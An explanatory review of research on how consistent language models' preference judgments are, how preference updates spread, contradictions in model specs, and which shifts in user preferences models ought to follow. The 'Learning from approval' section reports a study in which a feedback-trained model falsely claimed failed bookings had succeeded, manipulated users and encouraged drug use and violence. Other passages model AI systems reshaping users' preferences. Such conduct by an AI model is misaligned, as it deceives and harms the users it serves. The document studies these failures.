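### Three tests of direct judgments

A language model that compares two answers directly doesn't have to give each one a score, so its preferences can form cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) proposes three measures of consistency for such judgments. It treats the model as a function $F(x_i,x_j)$ that returns the preferred item from a pair.

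Transitivity means that if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The measure is the share of $M$ randomly chosen groups of $K$ items whose judgments contain no cycle:

$$s_{\text{tran}}(K)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{group } m \text{ has no cycle}\big].$$

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would avoid a cycle in 75% of groups of three, but in only 12% of groups of five.

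Commutativity means that the order of presentation does not matter. For a set of $n$ items, the measure is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same item in both orders:

$$s_{\text{comm}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i,x_j)=F(x_j,x_i)\big].$$

If a model picks whichever of A and C comes first but judges the other two pairs the same way in both orders, it scores 2/3.

Negation invariance means that the model reverses its choice when the question is reversed. If it picks C when asked which of A and C is better, it should pick A when asked which is worse. With $\tilde F$ for the answer to the reversed question and $\neg F$ for the opposite of the original choice,

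$$s_{\text{neg}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{1}\big[\tilde F(x_i,x_j)=\neg F(x_i,x_j)\big].$$

With three answers there are six ordered comparisons, so a model that fails on one of them scores 5/6.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent. Transitivity over groups of five summaries ranged from 83% to 96%, commutativity from 53% to 78%, and negation invariance from 49% to 85%. A model could do well on one test and poorly on another. Mistral 7B scored 95% on transitivity but only 60% on commutativity and 51% on negation invariance. Random answers would score 50% on each of the last two.

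All ten models became less transitive on this task when asked to reason step by step. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may apply a different standard to each comparison when they reason. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles when models reasoned before comparing two answers, even though their judgments became more accurate.

### Newer models

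Cycles have become rare in some settings. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random groups of three contained a cycle, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity between 0.957 and 1 for choices among investments. Judgments of long answers were less consistent in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), with violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

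Moral choices are less orderly, and averaging can hide this. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama 4 which of two acts was worse. The acts violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model judged six sets of acts in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice on every pair. Random choices would pass this test about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices were far from random. But only 8 sets passed when the model also had to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious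 in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have coherent and nearly identical rankings, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both presentation orders, so their low cycle rates may overstate how consistent a model would be in a single conversation. Wasson and colleagues, however, tested the models with reasoning switched off and measured only first-token probabilities.

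Random variation does not explain all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether any single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices of seven open language models. If one could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A would beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The language models broke this rule more often than chance allows in nearly every task. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

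Chawla and colleagues argue that a model may instead mix several coherent rankings. If it uses the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B a third of the time each, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took about five. An update could plausibly add to the mixture if the model sometimes judged by the old standard and sometimes by the new one, but the study did not compare models before and after an update.

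The order of the answers still affects some recent judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of answers shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of this, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but was still 12.5 points away. These figures can understate the problem, because a bias towards the first answer on some questions cancels out a bias towards the second on others.

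Models can also give inconsistent answers when a statement is negated. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, presented 16 models with 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree that someone "should" or "should not" do something. They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Among small open models, support rose from 24% to 77% when the wording became negative, because the models disagreed with each statement about three quarters of the time. Among American commercial models, support rose from 25% to 34% on average, but from 40% to 98% when the question was whether a poor man should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery.

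The counting rule exaggerates support. When people read a sample of the responses, 38% of those counted as support did not endorse the action. The models also had to give their verdict before explaining it. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to wording, so reasoning may help with negation even though it made pairwise judgments less transitive in the earlier tests.

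### Consistency before and after training

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from REPAIR, the remedy Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024. REPAIR cleans up training data by scoring each answer as its wins minus losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the answers by score and uses the ranking to generate a new set of comparisons without contradictions. It can also add reversed questions about which answer is worse.

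The researchers simulated noise by flipping 10% of the labels in a dataset where people compared summaries. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the noisy data and on two repaired versions.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
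| REPAIR with reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and commutativity came from ordinary training, even on noisy data. Negation invariance fell slightly until the researchers trained the model on reversed questions. A model that learns to rate supportive advice as better than a refusal may therefore still choose the advice when asked which response is worse.

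REPAIR would not solve the three-answer problem. Each answer has one win and one loss, so they tie. If the new comparison counts twice, REPAIR ranks them C, B, A, as Bradley-Terry does, and generates consistent data that favour leaving out the referral. REPAIR treats contradictions as noise and has no information about which comparison is out of date. *ELSPR* (2025) also removes contradictory preferences from a judge's training data, so it may have the same problem after a policy change.

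Other before-and-after evidence is less conclusive. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) compared base Llama models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that the fine-tuned Llama 3 models accounted for most of the transitivity failures. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the answers more variable but could not establish the cause. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its accuracy on unseen preferences rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but they did not report how often its preferences formed cycles afterwards.

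None of the studies discussed here measures logical consistency over a series of preference updates. Liu and colleagues trained a model once on one kind of judgment, and its existing preferences had not been withdrawn.

### Does a change reach the cases it implies?

A model could pass all three tests on questions about anxiety and still refuse to discuss grief. Researchers have studied a similar problem in model editing, which changes a single fact in a model without retraining it on a large dataset. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that must change with it. For example, if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also place the Colosseum in France. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as more logical steps separate a question from the edited fact.

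Moral judgments are harder to test than facts because their implications are less definite. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 1,200 edits to such judgments. One edit changes what cheating in an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". That edit doesn't determine what the model should now think of plagiarism, whereas Messi's new team does determine his league. The benchmark includes paraphrases, where the edit should still apply, and neighbouring judgments, which should stay the same. This is close to a paraphrase test for preference updates, but the main experiments used GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, and edited single judgments instead of training on a new policy.

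The reason for a preference change can determine whether it should extend to related topics. If a company allows advice about anxiety because it wants to support people through ordinary emotional difficulties, the change should extend to grief, but not if the company allows it because clinicians have reviewed the model's answers about anxiety. The same training examples fit both reasons, so the examples alone don't show how far the change should extend.

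In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, two models were given identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences after training on documents that explained the values behind those preferences. One model's documents based the preferences on affordability and the other's on support for America. Each model generalised towards the value in its own documents. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching the underlying principles could work better in unfamiliar situations. A developer who changes a policy may therefore need to train the model on the reasons for the new policy as well as on new answers.

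*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt. Each training prompt includes a random set of principles, and the researchers test the model on principles and subjects that were absent from training. This approach could let a developer change the principles without retraining the model, but the model can apply them coherently only if they are compatible.

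### Contradictions in the policy itself

Written policies can contain contradictions before any training begins. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's Model Spec of 18 August 2026. It divided the Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules that have the same level of authority, because the Spec already settles conflicts between levels. To report a contradiction, a language model had to describe a situation in which two rules applied and no response could satisfy both. It also had to explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict.

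This produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer's program asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to return only the translation, while another requires it to point out the false premise. In another, a user asks for comments in a piece of broken code and wants only the code back. Fixing the error would go beyond the request, but leaving it would mean returning code that does not run. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. Its later reorganisation, in October, may have removed some of these conflicts.

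When Xie and colleagues asked for contradictions without requiring this evidence, the language model reported 221, of which only three were real. In most of the false alarms, the model had overlooked an exception or an example elsewhere in the Spec. The stricter method compares only two rules at a time, so it can still miss contradictions that involve three or more. In the three-answer example, any two of the preferences are compatible, but all three together conflict. A revision can also create a contradiction by moving a rule to a level where it no longer outranks another, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

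In an earlier study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the Spec through models' behaviour. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. One judge, o3, was also one of the five. All five answers failed or were ambiguous on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Some of these cases involved direct conflicts, such as between assuming good intentions and avoiding harm.

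This evidence is less direct, since all five models may fail because of their training rather than a fault in the Spec. The judges also agreed with each other in only 68% to 77% of cases. Some disagreements came from different readings of the same rule, so one judge could score an updated model as compliant while another scored it as non-compliant.

### Changing a judgment and staying coherent

A model is logically consistent if its judgments fit together at one time, and stable if they stay the same over time. Suppose the old model ranked answer A above B and B above C, and two different updates teach it to prefer C to A.

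| Model | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | A | B | A |
| First update | A | C | C |
| Second update | A | B | C |

The first update changes two judgments and produces a coherent ranking of C, A, B. The second changes only one but produces a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy all three preferences. The second model still looks more stable because it has fewer negative flips when scored against the old answers.

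## Which changes in preference should a model follow, and how fast?

Even a developer who could change a model's preferences without breaking anything else would have to decide which changes to make. A model that follows its users quickly will pick up random errors, passing fashions and wishes that it has encouraged, while one that follows them slowly will keep applying norms that people had good reason to give up. The discount rate in NS-DPO sets this speed, but that solves only part of the problem, because a bad change can happen at the same pace as a good one.

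### Whose preferences count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. OpenAI's Model Spec would have the assistant follow the later, explicit instruction. But suppose the assistant had since been soothing Alice's worries about her health, because that satisfied her more than encouraging healthy habits did. She now sincerely wants the fast food, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

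To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. Their version has five parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\,\Theta,\,\mathcal{A},\,\mathcal{T},\,R_\theta\rangle.$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states of the world, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a state of mind, which includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, and has a reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person after action $a$, so an action can change both. If no course of action is best under $R_\theta$ for every state of mind $\theta$ the person could reach, the developer has to choose which of those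 states of mind should count.

In one paper's main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it then leaves him alone, he changes back. Bob rates the two actions differently depending on whether he is currently a conspiracy theorist.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
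|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The next table gives the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob, for four answers to whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Always leave him alone | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (Bob at the start) | 30 | −300 |
| Current (Bob at each step) | 30 | 100 |
| Final (Bob at the end) | 30 | 300 |
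| Privileged (a state of mind the developer picks, here the original Bob) | 30 | −300 |

If each step is judged by Bob's preferences at that time, converting him gives a reward of -100 at first and +100 at every later step, so the total is positive by the third step. If his final preferences are used instead, the total is positive after a single step, because only the converted Bob's opinion matters. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this second case, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

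Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started out believing them, the system would keep him believing and pull him back whenever he lost interest. Retraining on his latest preferences might not help, because he would ask for more of the same. A system that serves initial preferences can also still influence the user. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

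Privileged preferences work well if the developer picks the right state of mind, but the scores don't show which one is right. Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this with a second example that has the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when tired, but once energised she wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, yet any rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

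A more cautious rule lets the system follow a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable state of mind expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from helping Diana, because tired Diana objects.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans prevents only some kinds of influence. Over two steps, converting Bob earns $-100+100=0$ and leaving him alone earns 20, so a system that counts current preferences and plans only two steps ahead will leave him alone. By contrast, clickbait earns reward immediately but loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead will avoid it.

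Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either reward harmful influence or make the system too cautious. Their analysis assumes that the system already knows how a person would score every action in every state of mind, so more accurate data about preferences would not remove the problem.

### Learning from approval

These examples assume a system that finds the best strategy for its objective. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training also finds such strategies. They took a Llama 3 8B model that had already had safety training and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to respond to a failed booking tool by claiming that the booking had succeeded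 or by talking the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

The model learned this behavior even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded it, and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. However, the prompts hinted at which users were gullible or over-dependent, so the model could identify them more easily than it might in real conversations.

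Mixing safety examples into the training raised the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the behaviour. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, but OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after a milder failure with real users.

### Feedback between a model and its users

A model can also distort people's views without manipulating anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) considers users who tell an AI what they believe and then ask it for advice. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and passes on the result. Each user treats the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence again every round.

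Suppose $N-1$ users share one AI. Let $a$ be the weight that the AI gives each user's view and $b$ the weight that each user gives the AI's. The researchers prove that the group settles on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\,ab>1.$$

Below this threshold, the group converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 cross it. More users lower the threshold for $a$ and $b$, although people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group.

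In a simulation, 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents started with divided views on questions such as the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. After 200 rounds of consulting a shared authority, they held nearly the same view. Language models told to trust an authority may converge more easily than people do, however. In real chat records, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new GPT releases and stayed lower, but in other cases it rose. These drops are weak evidence of a feedback loop because a new release can also change who uses a model and what they use it for.

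The proof concerns questions that have a true answer, and many questions about preferences have none. The same loop could still mislead a developer who retrains a model on its users' latest judgments. Agreement would seem to grow with every round, even though users had contributed little independent opinion since the first.

### Assistants that hold on to old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, that assistants tie people to values they would otherwise outgrow. In their model, each user has values $V$, and a personal assistant keeps an estimate of them, $M$. A third quantity, $E$, represents the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. For a single user, the equations are

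$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The user learns from experience at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. The researchers call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards the values it has on record. The full simulation has 1,000 users with 60 dimensions of values, and adds random exploration and a pull towards the values of each user's social contacts.

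If social conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user trails behind by

$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\frac{v}{w}.$$

With the default settings ($w=0.05$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant doesn't pull the user at all. Raising only $\alpha$ to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. Raising only $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps, because the assistant then pulls the user towards more recent values.

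The gap between the user and the assistant is only $v/\lambda$, or 10 steps by default, for any $\alpha$. An assistant can therefore match its user closely while both fall further behind, and the user has no reason to stop trusting it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also prove that total error always rises with $\alpha$ when conditions change steadily. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the assistant can affect a user's values only by pulling them backwards and that $E$ is right by definition. They also assume that the pull stays the same when a dissatisfied user stops using the assistant.

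After a sudden change in norms, simulated users with $\alpha=0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha=0.5$ stayed far from the new values for the rest of the 150-step run. Tomašev and colleagues call the second group trapped, but they also prove that the model always returns to equilibrium, so a strong pull (high $\alpha$) delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. With the default settings, the model's equations imply that the slowest-shrinking part of the gap falls by 63% about every 45 steps at $\alpha=0.1$ and every 128 steps at $\alpha=0.5$.

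If everyone faces the same conditions, social ties don't change the population's average path. They can help individuals by cancelling out random exploration, but they do harm when groups have different needs. If two groups would do best at +1 and −1 and social influence is as strong as individual learning, the groups end up at about +0.33 and −0.33. With very strong ties, both end up at the average of 0, which suits neither group.

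The delay grows if institutions also follow public opinion. If they respond to it as fast as people learn, conditions change half as fast as outside causes alone would change them. With the default assistant, they change only a third as fast.

Faster learning protects users in this model, whereas in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* giving more weight to users' views brings the group closer to lock-in. Users in the first model keep learning from the world, so an assistant that learns quickly picks up new information, but users' reports in the second increasingly repeat what the AI told them. Following people quickly is therefore safer when their views come from experience outside the conversation.

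Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant that weakens its pull and learns faster when its user is far from $E$. This worked in simulation, but a real assistant would need to know which values suit current conditions, which is the question in dispute. They acknowledge that it would have to rely on indirect signals, and that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, where keeping older values could protect people.

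### Nine centuries of changing values

If values have changed in regular ways, developers could test a method on history before relying on it for future updates. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a test from 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on texts from the period to represent people of that time. They then used 5,104 questions to score each model on 19 dimensions covering moral rules, values and worldviews.

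The test has three tasks, and in each one a method aligns an AI model to the preferences of one century after another. In Follow, the score depends on how closely the AI's values match those of the current century. In Predict, matching the values of later centuries earns more credit. In Coevolve, the stand-in for humanity also trains on the AI's answers, and the score measures how far the stand-in's values advance along the historical path.

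Lifelong methods apply RLHF or DPO to each century's preferences in turn. Extrapolative methods predict future preferences from the trend and train on those. In a simple linear version, each pair of answers has a label of +1 or −1. The predicted label is twice the latest label minus the one before it. A label that has just changed from −1 to +1 becomes +3, while one that has stayed at +1 remains +1, so the method gives the most weight to preferences that have just changed.

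The table shows the DPO results. For Follow and Predict, training in each century continued from the previous century's model. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolating one century | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolating two centuries | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, following each century was the best strategy even for Predict, and extrapolation did best only in Coevolve. With RLHF, extrapolating two centuries did best on both Follow (6.75) and Predict (29.49), provided that training restarted from the original model each time. But in Coevolve, extrapolating damaged the models so badly that the researchers couldn't score them. They call the results exploratory, and because the results reversed between DPO and RLHF, they don't support preferring extrapolation in general.

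History is an attractive test because it includes changes that almost everyone now endorses, such as the abolition of slavery. A model that permanently enforced the majority views of a slave-owning society would have hindered abolition. We can't tell from a survey of present opinion which of today's majority views will look equally wrong later.

Predict and Coevolve reward closeness to later values, so they treat later values as better. The researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but a method that correctly predicted a turn towards persecution would also score well. Tomašev and colleagues' concession about harmful change applies here too. The examples of Bob and Diana raise a related doubt, because a record of how preferences changed doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

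The historical texts in *ProgressGym* are almost entirely in English, and the paper reports that its models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before its historical training, so later values may have influenced the models of earlier centuries. The nine centuries provide only eight transitions, each far longer than the time between updates to a commercial model. *ProgressGym* can test whether a method keeps up with changing preferences, but people have to judge separately whether those preferences changed for the better.

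### What should a developer follow?

Tracking current preferences respects people's right to change their minds, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which changes are justified. Developers can reduce noise in people's stated preferences by asking again later and averaging the answers. Asking people to think harder may not be enough to make their answers consistent. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took longer over a case were somewhat less consistent, so their changes of mind weren't simply due to haste.

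Manipulation is a more serious objection to tracking preferences, because a preference that a model has induced can be stable and sincere. Tracking is therefore easier to defend for things like tone and formatting than for advice to vulnerable people. A user with anxiety may give high ratings to a model that tells them to avoid everything that frightens them, and may keep rating that advice highly.

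A developer can guard against this by keeping a core of rules fixed and letting the rest change with users' preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec does something similar with its firm boundaries. A rule against helping with a poisoning would then hold even if ratings began to favour such help. But a fixed core written today may preserve our mistakes, just as one written in any earlier century would have preserved the mistakes of its time.

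A fixed core can also make different groups more alike. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a constitution that pulls every assistant towards one set of values. With $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the pull of the constitution all at 0.1, and individual learning at 0.05, two groups that would do best at +1 and −1 end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even without any social ties. A core that only forbids certain actions should have a weaker effect, because it need not pull anyone who stays within the limits. This favours a short list of prohibitions over a detailed account of good values.

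Somebody still has to decide when to amend the core. A model could follow only those changes that an accountable process has approved, with published reasons and a way to challenge them. Carroll and colleagues give this approach indirect support by showing that a formula can't settle which changes are legitimate. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, researchers drew a model's principles from public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues report that the resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Public input can therefore produce a workable target, though the experiment didn't test how well the public would revise it over time.

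Waiting for a panel's approval delays updates. If norms shift steadily and the panel meets once a year, the policy will be six months out of date on average, even before any delay for training. Developers can shorten the wait for minor preferences by not requiring approval for them, and they can still reverse a faulty update immediately. It is harder to address the possibility that panel members formed their opinions with help from the same models. Recording the reasons for each decision would at least let later reviewers check whether those reasons still hold.

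Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to address how preferences form. They argue that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. Limiting a model's influence on preferences would also make the other approaches more reliable, because ratings and public votes would better reflect what people want independently of the model.

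But useful advice also influences people. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A strict ban on influence would rule out such conversations, along with Diana's trainer and much of therapy and teaching.

A narrower rule would allow influence but avoid rewarding the model for it, for example by excluding ratings that the model could improve by changing the user's mind. This would remove the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied, but it would not stop feedback loops, which can arise without such an incentive. To detect those, developers would have to compare changes in users' views with changes in the views of similar people who don't use the model. That comparison will become harder as more people use such models or talk to others who do.
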